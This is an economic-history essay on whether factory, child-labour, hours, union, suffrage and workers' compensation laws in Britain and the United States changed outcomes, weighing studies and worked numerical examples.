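The switch to steam power cannot explain a fall that fast. Nardinelli estimated that children made up about 14 per cent of workers in steam-powered mills and 21 per cent in water-powered ones. If every water mill had switched to steam within three years, children's overall share would have fallen only from 15.9 to 14 per cent. Even if every mill had become like those in Manchester, it would have fallen to 11 per cent. So the law probably caused most of the fall, unless the returns were wrong.

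Nardinelli thought owners had no reason to hide children, since MPs would hesitate to restrict an industry that plainly depended on them. That is reasonable for the years before enforcement, but once inspectors were enforcing the Act, an owner with a twelve-year-old working full days had good reason to record the child as thirteen.

You and Tertzakian checked the census of March 1851, which listed everyone's occupation, against mill records. Two large cotton firms, the Strutt mills in Derbyshire and Quarry Bank, kept the school registers and age certificates that the 1844 Act required. The registers gave the names of the half-timers at work in the census week, and the certificates gave their parents' names and where they lived. You and Tertzakian then looked for the same children in the census. They found 153 of the 174 half-timers at the Strutt mills, and the census listed 57 of these as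 scholars or gave them no occupation. At Quarry Bank they found 31 of 34, and the census listed 11 as scholars. The census had therefore missed the work of more than a third of the children they could trace.

Families, rather than careless enumerators, seem to have decided whether half-timers were recorded as workers or scholars, since both entries appear in all the larger districts. Where the census missed one of two siblings at the mill, it was always the younger. Parents may have thought of a nine-year-old's fifteen pence as a small extra, or been wary of writing down a job the child had started before the legal age.

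You and Tertzakian then multiplied the census figures by one and a half, first for cotton alone and then for all textiles.

| Source | Children under 13 in textiles |
|---|---|
| Inspectors' returns, factories, 1835 | 56,000 |
| Inspectors' returns, factories, 1838 | 33,000 |
| Census of England and Wales, 1851, uncorrected | about 48,000 |
| Same, with cotton corrected | 58,000 |
| Same, with all textiles corrected | 72,000 |

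They conclude that the sharp fall after the 1833 Act never happened. However, the two sets of figures are not fully comparable. The inspectors counted children in factories, whereas the census recorded occupations and so included children winding yarn or weaving at home. This may be why even the uncorrected census figure is well above the inspectors' 33,000. The industry had also grown a great deal between 1838 and 1851.

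Cotton is a cleaner test because most of its workers were in factories by 1851. Tuttle quotes a calculation from the inspectors' returns that children under 13 were 4.6 per cent of operatives in 1850. With 331,000 people in the cotton factories, that would be about 15,000 children. You and Tertzakian estimate just under 30,000 for England and Wales from the corrected census, and about 34,000 from the ratio of half-timers to men in Quarry Bank's wage books, though they think large mills employed more children than most. If these estimates are even roughly right, the inspectors' returns missed many children, perhaps half, and part of the fall between 1835 and 1838 was probably a fall in what mills reported.

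The evidence from the Strutt mills alone is harder to interpret. You and Tertzakian see no clear decline there between 1838 and 1844, but children's share of the workforce fell from 22.0 per cent in March 1841 to 11.5 per cent in March 1844, or from roughly 260 children to 120. The drop was large, but it came during and just after a severe trade slump. The number of children then held steady from 1845 to 1860 and fell afterwards. In the national returns, by contrast, children's share rose from 4.6 per cent in 1850 to 10.4 per cent in 1869, so this one firm is a doubtful guide to the whole industry.

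Better machines did not end child labour at Quarry Bank mill. By 1851 it employed no children on its throstles, improved spinning frames on which the thread seldom broke. But 16 children worked half-time at winding, 11 at the spinning mules and 9 at carding (combing the raw cotton before spinning). As the mill grew, new jobs for children in some rooms replaced those that machines had eliminated in others.

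Later changes in the law had clearer effects. The 1874 Act raised the minimum age from eight to ten but exempted children who had started work before 1875. Nardinelli found that many children started early to qualify, so child employment rose just before the rule took effect. By Tuttle's figures, textiles and dyeing employed 241,500 workers under 15 in 1851, 198,300 in 1871 and 141,500 in 1881. More than half of that fall came in the 1870s, when Parliament was making school compulsory. This suggests that the schooling laws mattered a good deal, although wages were also rising and Tuttle thinks the laws came too late to matter much.

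The Acts also shortened the working day of children who were still employed, which counts of child workers don't show. A nine-year-old who might have worked twelve hours a day in 1830 worked six and a half in 1851 and spent three at school. The Gregs, who owned Quarry Bank, and the Strutts filled in the registers week after week. Both families ran model villages and had the resources to keep these records, but smaller mills may have been much less careful.

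### Age limits in the United States

The American dispute has followed a similar course. Whaples's encyclopedia article on American child labour reports that between 1880 and 1930 the share of children aged 10 to 15 with jobs fell from 32.5 to 6.4 per cent for boys and from 12.2 to 2.9 per cent for girls. Over the same period most states set minimum ages for factory work, usually 14, although most of the South still had none in 1900. Southern states resisted hardest. *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) describes how opponents often denied there was a problem and praised the effect of work on children.

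In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods made by young children, and it later taxed firms that employed them. The Supreme Court struck down both laws. Congress passed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Only the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 survived in the courts, and child labour had largely disappeared by then. Whaples notes that the Act's minimum wage also made most children too expensive to hire.

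Whaples reports that most economic historians give the laws little credit for the decline in child labour. The main evidence comes from Moehling's *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999). A state that set a minimum age of 14 might also have been building schools or growing richer, so a simple difference-in-differences between states could mislead. Moehling therefore also compared thirteen-year-olds with fourteen-year-olds in the same state, since the limit did not cover the older group. Work among thirteen-year-olds fell where states adopted the limit, but it also fell among children whom no limit covered, and Moehling concluded that the laws explained very little of the decline. States may have found it easiest to ban child labour once employers had less demand for it.

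Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used complete census records for 1880, 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, rather than the samples earlier researchers had used, and found that the laws had large effects. The effects were largest in the biggest cities, for the children of immigrants, and where parents worked in manufacturing and textiles. An alternative version of the paper, *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, reports little effect in rural areas or on Black children.

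The data matter partly because of sample size. Suppose a state has 40,000 thirteen-year-olds and 5 per cent of them work in factories. A one-in-a-hundred sample would include about 20 of these workers. If a new law takes a quarter of them out of the factories, the sample shows a drop from 20 to 15, which could easily be chance. The full census shows a drop from 2,000 to 1,500, which is too large to put down to chance. Complete records also let researchers look separately at the groups the law was likely to affect. In 1900 about two-thirds of working boys aged 10 to 15 worked on farms, which the factory laws did not cover. Only about 8 or 9 in every hundred boys that age had any other kind of job, so even a law that halved their number would barely show in the national average.

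The estimates also depend on the years covered. Manacorda (2003), in *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members*, points out that Moehling's data end in 1910, that she found a stronger effect after 1900 than before, and that enforcement had become much stricter by 1920. But *Were School Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective and for Whom?* (2009), which covers 1900 to 1920, found that the laws cut child labour by only 2 to 4 per cent. Better data and later dates probably explain only part of the disagreement.

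Manacorda's own findings suggest a further difficulty. In 1920, when more of the children in a household worked, each of the others was less likely to work and more likely to be at school. A law that keeps a thirteen-year-old out of work may therefore push an older brother into a job. Moehling's method would then overstate the law's effect, because more of the fourteen-year-olds used for comparison would be working as a result of the law. Moehling found little effect anyway, so correcting for this bias would not strengthen the case that the laws worked.

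Proof of age made a large difference, as it had in Britain. Schuman recounts that Camella Teoli, a girl from the mill town of Lawrence, Massachusetts, told Congress in 1912 that her father had paid four dollars for papers giving her age as 14 when she was 13. A machine at the mill later tore off part of her scalp. Fagernäs (2014), in *Papers, please!*, found that minimum-age laws were twice as effective at reducing under-age work among children born after their state began requiring birth registration. Parents resisted the change, according to a Jotwell review of a history of the birth certificate, because the state's record now counted for more than their word or the date in the family Bible. It took decades and a large bureaucracy before inspectors could reliably tell a child's age.

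### The eight-hour day

American men had no equivalent of the Ten Hours Act for most of the nineteenth century. Hundreds of thousands of workers struck for an eight-hour day in May 1886, but few of them kept any gains for long. The largest change came between 1914 and 1919, when the share of American factory workers with a scheduled week of 48 hours or less rose from about one in eight to nearly half.

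The First World War had made workers scarce. Factories were expanding to fill war orders, while immigration, which had supplied many people willing to work long weeks, had nearly stopped. In a 1990 study, Robert Whaples attributed about half of the fall in hours to the economic boom, which raised real wages and let workers choose more leisure. He attributed about a fifth to lower immigration and about a seventh to the growth of unions. Factory electrification, laws and government policy contributed too. These shares are rough, because the labour shortage that raised wages also made strikes easier to win. Political decisions also mattered at particular moments, as in 1916, when Congress gave railway workers an eight-hour day to head off a national strike.

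The Fair Labor Standards Act set a standard week of 44 hours in 1938 and lowered it to 40 by 1940. Employers could exceed it if they paid time and a half for the extra hours. The rule affected few factories at first because the Depression had already cut the average factory week to about 36 hours in 1938. Employers might also get around it by lowering the basic hourly rate, so that a worker on 50 hours kept the same hours and weekly wage even with overtime pay.

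Dora Costa tested this in a 2000 study of wholesale trade, which the Act covered, and retail trade, which was largely exempt. Long weeks became less common in wholesale trade than in retail. The early effect was larger in the South, apparently because the new minimum wage stopped many employers there from cutting hourly pay to offset the cost of overtime. Neither study suggests that law caused most of the decline in American working hours, although the Act probably kept the week from lengthening again in wholesale trade once the Depression ended.

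### When American states loosen the rules

Child labour has recently become a subject of debate again in the United States. Federal law lets children take most non-farm jobs from the age of 14, with limits on their hours until 16, and bars anyone under 18 from hazardous non-farm work. Farm children may start younger. States can add stricter rules but cannot permit what federal law forbids. Between 2021 and 2023, ten states introduced or passed bills to weaken their protections, while industry groups lobbied for looser rules, citing labour shortages and parents' rights.

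Amuedo-Dorantes and Bucheli (2025), in *Shifting Standards, Rising Risks*, studied earlier changes of this kind, between 2008 and 2021. They counted the minors whom federal investigators found working illegally in each county, and compared counties in states that had loosened their rules with counties in states that had not. Five years after a state loosened its rules, the number was 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, while in states that tightened their rules it was 20 per cent lower. They used a method designed for laws that start at different times, and the result held when they excluded states that had tightened their rules from the comparison.

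Federal limits were the same in every state and did not change during the period, so a looser state rule did not change what counted as a federal violation. Employers may have followed the state rule because it was the one they knew. But the data include only the violations that investigators found, and investigators may look harder in a state that has just made news by weakening its law. Only a few states tightened or loosened their rules. The estimate is good evidence that state rules affect what employers do, but the exact figure of 20 per cent is less reliable.

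Reported child labour violations in the United States have risen by more than 400 per cent since 2015. *Contemporary Child Labor and Declining School Attendance in the U.S.* (Sorensen, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) examines how demand for young workers affects schooling. It identifies the industries with the most child labour violations for their size, then estimates their growth in each area from the area's earlier mix of industries and national growth rates. This avoids counting growth that happened because local teenagers were already leaving school. Where the share of jobs in these industries rose by ten percentage points, public school attendance fell by 6.9 points among children aged 6 to 17, by 20.2 points among Black children and by 29.1 points among children living on farms. Some of the children who left public schools had moved to private schools or home schooling.

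Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to demand for illegal child labour, but their data cannot fully establish that. The survey they used records jobs only for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can legally work any number of hours outside hazardous occupations. Some of the teenagers who left school were probably working legally, so enforcing the present law would not return them to school.

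## Unions, strikes and the vote

Most of the people protected by the early Factory Acts could not vote, and until 1824 British workers who joined together to ask for higher pay were breaking the law. By 1924 unions were legal, most adults could vote, and the Labour Party, which unions had helped to found, had formed its first government. Workers had clearly gained influence over the law, but it is much less clear how many reforms they caused, because landowners, employers and rival politicians often had their own reasons for supporting those reforms.

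### Stopping work and voting

Suppose a mill takes in £200 a week after paying for its cotton and coal. It pays 100 workers £1 each and spends £60 on rent and interest, which leaves the owner £40. The workers ask for 5 per cent more, which would cost him £5 a week. If they all stop work, he takes in nothing and still owes the £60, so each week of the strike costs him £100 compared with normal running, the same as twenty weeks of the pay rise. But the workers also lose £100 a week between them, so the outcome depends on who can hold out longer.

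Workers need a strike fund to outlast the owner, who can usually live on his savings. They must also be hard to replace. If he can hire 60 people at the old wage and run 60 per cent of his machines, he breaks even, and the strike costs him only his usual profit of £40 a week. The strikers also have to hold together, even though anyone who goes back early draws full pay and still gets the rise if the others win.

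Skilled workers met these conditions more easily because they could afford union dues and were hard to replace. The London dockers had neither advantage when they struck in 1889, but they won a wage of sixpence an hour, partly because Australian supporters sent about £30,000 to feed the strikers' families.

Workers give up much less to vote than to strike, and a vote can produce a law that binds every employer, including those whose workers have no union. But this works only if politicians believe the new voters could decide an election, and if those voters can choose freely. Until 1872 British voters declared their choice in public, where a landlord or employer could hear it.

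### Britain from 1799 to 1918

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it an offence for workers to join together for higher pay or shorter hours. Magistrates could try workers without a jury and jail them for up to three months. The 1800 Act also forbade employers to combine to cut wages, but the authorities rarely prosecuted employers. Many trades kept their unions going as clubs that paid sickness and burial benefits.

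Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, after Francis Place, a London tailor, and Joseph Hume, an MP, persuaded a committee that the ban on unions itself caused much of the trouble. A wave of strikes followed. An Act of 1825 kept unions legal but banned "molesting" or "obstructing" others, words that courts could interpret broadly. In 1834 a judge sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia. They had sworn a secret oath when they joined a union.

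Campaigners for the vote met similar treatment. On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform. Magistrates sent in cavalry to arrest the main speaker, and the troops rode into the crowd with sabres. At least 15 people died and several hundred were injured. The event became known as Peterloo, after the battle of Waterloo. The government congratulated the magistrates, and Parliament tightened the laws on meetings and newspapers.

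Parliament extended the franchise, the right to vote, in four main stages.

| Act | Who gained the vote | Who still lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Men occupying town property worth £10 a year in rent, and some tenant farmers | More than four in five men, and all women |
| 1867 | Male householders in towns, and some lodgers | Most farm workers and many miners, and all women |
| 1884 | Male householders in the countryside | About four in ten men, and all women |
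| 1918 | Nearly all men from 21, and women from 30 who met a property test themselves or through a husband | Other women, until 1928 |

Workers who had supported the 1832 campaign got almost nothing from it, and many of them turned to Chartism. The People's Charter of 1838 demanded the vote for all men over 21, secret ballots, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for MPs and an end to the rule that MPs must own property. In November 1839 soldiers killed about twenty Chartists who marched on Newport in Wales. A petition in 1842 had more than three million signatures, but the Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing its supporters. The movement faded after a third petition failed in 1848, but by 1918 Parliament had enacted all of its demands except annual elections.

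Unions gained legal security after 1867, once many of their members could vote. The Trade Union Act of 1871 protected their funds and made clear that a union was not a criminal conspiracy merely because it interfered with trade. Another Act passed the same day made it easy to prosecute pickets, and unions campaigned against it until a new government allowed peaceful picketing in 1875. In 1901 the House of Lords ruled that the Taff Vale railway company could sue a union for its losses in a strike, which put every strike fund at risk. Many more unions then backed the new Labour Party. It won 29 seats in 1906, and that year the unions' voting strength helped them win the Trade Disputes Act, which protected them from such claims.

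### Did Parliament act out of fear?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, and asked why the rich did not simply give workers money instead. Suppose workers can threaten a revolt only one year in ten, when bread is expensive, and a successful revolt would be worth £3 a year to each of them. In the bad year the rich offer each worker £5. The workers know the payments will stop when the danger passes, and £5 every ten years averages only £0.50 a year. The vote is a more believable offer because workers can also use it in the years when they cannot threaten a revolt.

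Oddly, this implies that elites would have less need to share power if workers could threaten them all the time, because the elites would have to keep paying them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper, so the general logic is a safer guide than the original model's exact conditions.

The best evidence that fear of revolution helped extend the vote comes from the 1832 Reform Act. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) counts the Captain Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. The riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and voters who had seen the violence were more likely to back pro-reform politicians in 1831. Only about 344,000 people could vote then, most of them men with some property to lose. But rural poverty might have caused both the riots and the support for reform.

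The bill passed its first big test in the Commons, on 22 March 1831, by 302 votes to 301. With a majority of one, anything that changed a single MP's vote could have been decisive. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, used that vote to compare public opinion, political advantage and fear of revolution as explanations for the result, and found an important role for peaceful agitation and mass support. Another of their papers, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found only limited support for the idea that economic modernisation brought about the reform.

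In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues found the same link between credible threats and reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. But protest often failed in Britain. After Peterloo, Parliament passed harsher laws, and in 1848 the government met the Chartists with troops and tens of thousands of volunteer constables. The Chartists probably failed partly because middle-class men, who had joined the campaign of 1831, had since gained the vote and mostly sided with the government. In 1867 party advantage seems to have mattered more than protest. There had been unrest in Hyde Park the year before, but the Conservatives, who lacked a majority, also wanted to take the credit for reform from the Liberals.

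Employers sometimes wanted regulation for their own reasons. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that large steam-powered mills gained from the 1833 Factory Act because it hurt their water-powered rivals more. Water mills did employ more children, and they needed long days to make up for time lost when rivers ran low. Later in the century, Lancashire mill owners facing competition from Bombay pressed for factory laws in India, which got its first in 1881. Very few workers could vote for the Parliaments that passed the 1833 Act and the Ten Hours Act of 1847.

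Even so, employers' interests alone don't easily explain the laws. Most mill owners opposed the Ten Hours Act, and many landowning MPs who voted for it were angry with the mill owners over the repeal of the grain tariffs. Workers' campaigns put the demand before Parliament and kept it there for years, and the split between landowners and mill owners then gave the workers a chance to win.

### The Wagner Act and American incomes

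American workers had been striking on a large scale for decades before the Wagner Act of 1935 guaranteed most private-sector workers the right to organise. The Act set up the National Labor Relations Board to hold workplace votes on whether to have a union, and it required employers to negotiate pay and conditions with workers as a group, which is known as collective bargaining. The Supreme Court upheld the law five to four in 1937. During the Second World War the government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts, and the share of households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945.

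Income inequality fell sharply over the same years, but so did unemployment, and taxes on the rich went up. Official surveys did not include a question about union membership until 1973, so economists had little data for testing the connection between unions and inequality. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) uses more than 500 opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, with about 980,000 responses between 1936 and 1986. Gallup's early pollsters wanted to predict elections, so they interviewed too few southerners, and especially too few Black southerners, who mostly could not vote. Farber and colleagues reweighted the responses to match the census.

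They found that union households had incomes 10 to 20 per cent higher than similar non-union households, with a larger gap for less educated and non-white workers. When unions were at their largest, from the 1940s to the 1960s, their members were less educated than non-members and more likely to be non-white, so unions raised the pay of people who would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution.

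This explains more or less of the change in inequality depending on the method. Farber and colleagues measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 1 if one household has all of it.

| Method | Share of the fall in the Gini, 1936–68, due to unions | Share of the rise, 1968–2014, due to their decline |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on union households only | 24% | 10% |
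| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |
| Comparing years for the whole country | 35% | 21% |

The first method misses any effect on other workers, such as when a non-union firm raises pay to keep a union out. The last can include the effects of other changes in the same years, so Farber and colleagues treat its estimate as an upper bound.

States may also have become more equal for reasons that helped unions too. To address this, the paper looks at the growth in membership that national policy caused. The Wagner Act and the wartime contracts affected some states far more than others, mainly because of their existing industries. The most affected states had had more strikes than other states since at least 1914, but those strikes had generally failed. Strikes there led to lasting growth in membership only in the decade or so after 1935, when the federal government supported unions.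 This is good evidence that strikers need the law to support them, or at least not to oppose them.

Where these policies raised the share of households in unions by ten percentage points, the share of income going to the richest tenth fell by about 6.2 points. During the Korean War, much the same states got defence contracts, but without pro-union conditions, and neither union membership nor inequality changed in response. This suggests that the earlier fall in inequality wasn't simply the result of defence spending creating well-paid factory jobs.

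The estimate rests on two episodes and 47 states, and the result for the Wagner Act alone is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Farber and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in applying it to other periods. Even so, unions probably caused a substantial minority of the fall in inequality.

### Unions and deaths in coal mines

Unions also tried to make work safer. Three of the eleven points in the first constitution of the United Mine Workers, in 1890, were about miners' health and safety, and the union helped win the federal Coal Act of 1969. In unionised mines, its safety committees do their own inspections and accompany government inspectors. Under one national agreement, the committees could shut down a dangerous section of a mine.

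Even so, studies using data from the 1970s found that union mines reported at least as many injuries as non-union mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that this was partly due to underreporting at non-union mines, where miners may not report a bad back for fear of being fired. Deaths are much harder to hide, so she separated them and "traumatic" injuries, such as fractures and amputations, from the rest. She compared injuries per hour worked at 2,635 underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010, adjusting for each mine's size, age, productivity, mining method and past penalties.

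Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths than non-union mines. They also reported about 35 per cent more non-traumatic injuries, which may be because their miners felt freer to report them. The range for deaths is wide because the data included only 353 deaths, 75 of them in union mines.

Unions may not have caused the difference. Morantz had no data on individual miners' experience or pay, both of which may have been higher in union mines. Careless owners may also fight hardest to keep unions out, which would make unions look more effective than they are. But most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective. Comparing the same mine with and without a union would help, but only about 6 per cent of mines changed status, often during some other upheaval.

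The benefit was largest in big mines, where a union can more easily staff a safety committee. For traumatic injuries, the reduction was small and uncertain between 1993 and 1998, and about a third after that. When Morantz applied a method similar to an earlier study's to her own data, she still found fewer traumatic injuries and deaths in union mines. The earlier results may therefore have been partly right, and unions may have done little for safety in the 1970s, a decade of constant strikes, which would mean that organising did not automatically make mines safer.

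### Women's votes and children's deaths

American women gained the vote at different times in different states, so researchers can test what voting achieves without strikes. Wyoming was first, in 1869, and the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote nationwide in 1920, though in practice most Black women in the South still could not use it. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) compared child deaths in each state before and after its women could vote. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Only deaths from infectious diseases whose spread depends on hygiene fell.

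According to Miller, politicians responded at once to women's suffrage by spending more on public health, which paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. These taught parents to boil milk and wash their hands, which bacteriologists had recently shown to be important. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which funded similar work for mothers and infants. The historian J. Stanley Lemons attributed the act mainly to politicians' fear that women would punish them at the polls. Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, by which time it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

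States that gave women the vote early may simply have been more progressive. Miller's *Online Data Appendix Supplement* reports several checks on this. Child deaths were not already falling faster before women got the vote, and they did not fall after failed attempts to give women the vote. The effects also looked similar in states that had women's suffrage imposed on them, but that comparison has a margin of error larger than the effect, so it is weak evidence.

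After women gained the vote, city spending on charities, hospitals and prisons rose by more than half, but spending on sanitation and disease prevention rose by only about 6 per cent. Senators' votes became more progressive but House members' votes did not, which is odd because House members stand for election more often.

Another weakness is that each state's mortality records begin only when it joined the national system for registering deaths, so they do not cover the years around the suffrage laws of the four earliest states, Wyoming, Utah, Colorado and Idaho. Most of the evidence comes from states where women gained the vote in the 1910s or in 1920. The study also predates newer methods for estimating the effects of laws that start at different times. The direction of the result is convincing because the fall in deaths was confined to diseases that hygiene could prevent, but the exact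 size is not.

The vote could also affect how well a technical remedy worked. Sulfa drugs, the first effective treatment for infections after childbirth, reached the United States in 1937, and deaths in childbirth fell everywhere. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Maternal Mortality and Women's Political Voice*, found that deaths fell further in states where women had gained the vote before 1920. Maternal mortality in those states was already 11 per cent lower when the drugs arrived, and six years later it was 26 per cent lower. In 1936 Colorado, where women had voted since 1893, had about the same rate as Alabama, where they had voted since 1920. By 1950 Alabama's rate was twice Colorado's.

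Child deaths from pneumonia, which the drugs also treated, fell equally in both groups of states, so the early-suffrage states were not simply better at distributing medicine. However, Bhalotra and colleagues could not observe who received the drugs, and their estimates become less precise when they allow for trends that differ by region. The researchers suggest that women in the Senate helped, but only one or two of the 96 senators were women at any one time in those years.

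### Who was left out

Craft unions protected their members partly by keeping other people out. The main British engineering union did not admit women until 1943, and several American unions barred Black workers. The Wagner Act excluded farm and domestic workers, who included most Black workers in the South. Even so, the American unions that grew fastest after 1935 recruited many people the older unions had ignored. Farber and colleagues found that the new federal policies raised membership most among non-white workers.

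Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. *Municipal Housekeeping* (Carruthers and Wanamaker) attributes up to a third of the rise in school spending between 1920 and 1940 to women's suffrage. Because most Black southerners still could not vote, far more of the money went to white schools, and the racial gap in spending widened. *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* (Kose, Kuka and Shenhav) finds that suffrage still lengthened Black children's schooling. It raised the later earnings of most children who benefited, but not those of Black southerners.

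Britain's colonies got these rights much later. Indian unions had no clear legal status until 1926. After the reforms of 1919, only about five million of British India's roughly 250 million people could vote, even for provincial councils. Indian mill workers therefore depended largely on strikes and on laws made by people they could not vote out.

### As unions shrank

About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the 1950s, and about a tenth do now. British unions have lost about half their members since 1979. The household pay advantage of American union members has stayed roughly the same since the 1930s, so the main change is that far fewer people receive it. Among the underground mines that Morantz studied, the unionised share fell from 18.4 per cent in 1993 to 8.9 per cent in 2010.

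Farber and colleagues estimate that the decline of unions explains between a tenth and a fifth of the rise in American income inequality between 1968 and 2014. Economists disagree about how much of the rest was due to new technology, which raised the demand for educated workers faster than schools and colleges supplied them.

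## Accident compensation and social insurance

Around 1910, about nine in ten American workers had no union to press for safer machines, and employers often paid nothing when their machines maimed workers. Making employers pay for injuries can make them less common, but the effect depends heavily on how employers pay.

Suppose a guard costs a mill $100 a year and prevents one serious injury every five years. Each injury costs the worker $1,000 in lost pay and doctors' bills, so the guard prevents $200 of harm a year and is worth having. The owner, though, compares the guard's cost with what the injuries would cost him.

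| What the owner pays for an injury | What the guard saves him each year | Does he buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| $250 on average, because most injured workers get little | $50 | No |
| A fixed $600, through a premium that follows his own record | $120 | Yes |
| A fixed $600, through a premium shared equally by 20 similar mills | $6 | No |

Workers receive the same benefit in the last two cases, but more of them get hurt when the mills share the cost. The difference is experience rating, which bases each employer's insurance premium on its own accident record.

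### Proving the employer's fault

Under the law of negligence, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had failed to take proper care. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by using one of three defences. Assumption of risk applied if the worker had known the dangers when he took the job, as a steeplejack knows that he could fall. The fellow-servant rule applied if a workmate had caused the accident, so a miner could not claim if another miner had propped the roof badly. Contributory negligence applied if the worker had been careless too.

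Defenders of these rules argue that workers could ask for higher pay in dangerous jobs and use the extra to buy insurance. Dangerous jobs did often pay more. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, found that the extra pay covered about 38 per cent of the added expected loss from accidents in a sample of Maine workers, 63 per cent in a Kansas sample, and more than all of it in California. But insurers would not sell workers much cover, because they could not tell a careful miner from a reckless one and expected the reckless to be keenest to buy. In 1919 the insurer Aetna limited some coal miners to $250 of cover against accidental death, while a doctor could buy $10,000.

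Fishback and Kantor also compiled seven surveys of fatal accidents from before compensation laws. About 44 per cent of the families had received nothing from the employer, ranging from 22 per cent in Minnesota to 61 per cent in Illinois. The average payment, counting the families who got nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings, while the dead man's lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings.

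The small size of the payments is better evidence that the system was breaking its own rules than the large share of families who got nothing, since many accidents were nobody's fault or the worker's own. A family with a good case should have recovered most of the lost wages, but in three of the four surveys that gave the full range of payments, fewer than one family in a hundred received more than four years' earnings. A case could take four years to reach a final decision, and the witnesses usually worked for the employer and feared for their jobs, so most families settled for what the employer offered.

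### Fixed benefits instead of fault

Germany was the first country to replace this system on a large scale. Its liability law of 1871 made most injured workers prove the employer's fault, and few of them could afford to. The accident insurance law of 1884 took away their right to sue and gave them fixed benefits regardless of fault. According to *Incentives that Saved Lives* (Guinnane and Streb, 2012), a permanently disabled worker received two-thirds of his last earnings. A widow received 20 per cent of her husband's earnings until she remarried, and each child 15 per cent until the age of 15, up to a total of 60 per cent for the family. Employers paid the whole premium, although for the first thirteen weeks after an accident the injured worker relied on a sickness fund to which workers also contributed. The scheme covered almost three million workers in 1885 and 9.2 million in 1914.

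American states followed much later, but 43 of them passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, argue that employers, unions and insurers all expected to gain. By 1911, 23 states had limited the employers' three defences, up from seven in 1900, so employers faced more lawsuits and less predictable awards. Unions had found that weakening the defences still left many workers with nothing. Insurers hoped to sell policies covering whole workforces, so that they would not attract only reckless workers. Social reformers had more influence on details such as the level of benefits than on whether a state passed a law.

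Employers and workers could not have set up such a scheme by private agreement. Courts refused to enforce contracts in which a worker gave up the right to sue before any accident had happened, because workers might sell the right for too little, and 28 states had written this rule into law. Only a legislature could make the bargain binding. In 1911 a New York court struck down the state's compulsory law, so most other states let employers choose whether to join, but an employer who stayed out lost all three defences.

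New Jersey's law of 1911 was a model for many of the others. If a worker died, his widow and children received 45 per cent of his wage for up to 300 weeks, with a minimum of $5 a week and a maximum of $10, plus $100 for the funeral. The average American wage that year was $14.83 a week, and 45 per cent of that is $6.67. Over 300 weeks, or nearly six years, that comes to about $2,000.

The weekly payments have a present value of about $1,740, which is the sum that would fund them all if invested at the start at 5 per cent interest. Adding the funeral money gives the $1,840 that Fishback and Kantor (2000) report in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, or about two and a half years' pay. Based on the average in the earlier surveys, the same family could have expected roughly $400 under negligence law.

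The cost to the employer was small when spread over the workforce. In manufacturing, about two workers in every thousand died in accidents each year, ten lost a body part such as a finger, hand or eye, and 120 had temporary injuries that lasted long enough to qualify for benefits. At New Jersey's rates, compensation came to $8.81 a year per worker, or 1.19 per cent of pay. Insurers' running costs would have raised the premium to about 2 per cent.

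Most families of workers who died received compensation. In Ohio in 1915, only 2.9 per cent got nothing, and in Connecticut 9.4 per cent did. Wisconsin employers paid injured workers about 25 cents for every $100 of wages in 1906 and 82 cents in 1913, under the new law.

The early laws had large gaps. Most states left out farm workers, domestic servants and very small firms. The laws covered accidents but not diseases, which can take years to develop and are harder to trace to one employer. According to Fishback, California began to cover occupational diseases in 1915, but only 23 states covered any by 1939.

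### Who paid for the benefits

An employer who has to pay for insurance may offer lower wages to make up for it. In 1911, a Washington employer predicted of a proposed two-cent charge for first aid that "eventually the employer is going to take this 2 cents" out of the worker's pay.

Fishback and Kantor tested this in three dangerous industries, using differences in when states adopted the laws and what benefits they provided. They adjusted for product prices, working time and other influences on wages.

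| Industry | Change in hourly wages for each extra cent of expected benefits |
|---|---|
| Coal mining | −1.72 cents |
| Lumber | −1.04 cents |
| Unionised building trades | No clear change |

Employers paid about 1.67 cents in premiums for each cent of expected benefits. At that rate, coal miners paid the whole cost of their insurance through lower wages, and lumber workers paid about 60 per cent of it, or about 40 per cent with a different form of the wage equation.

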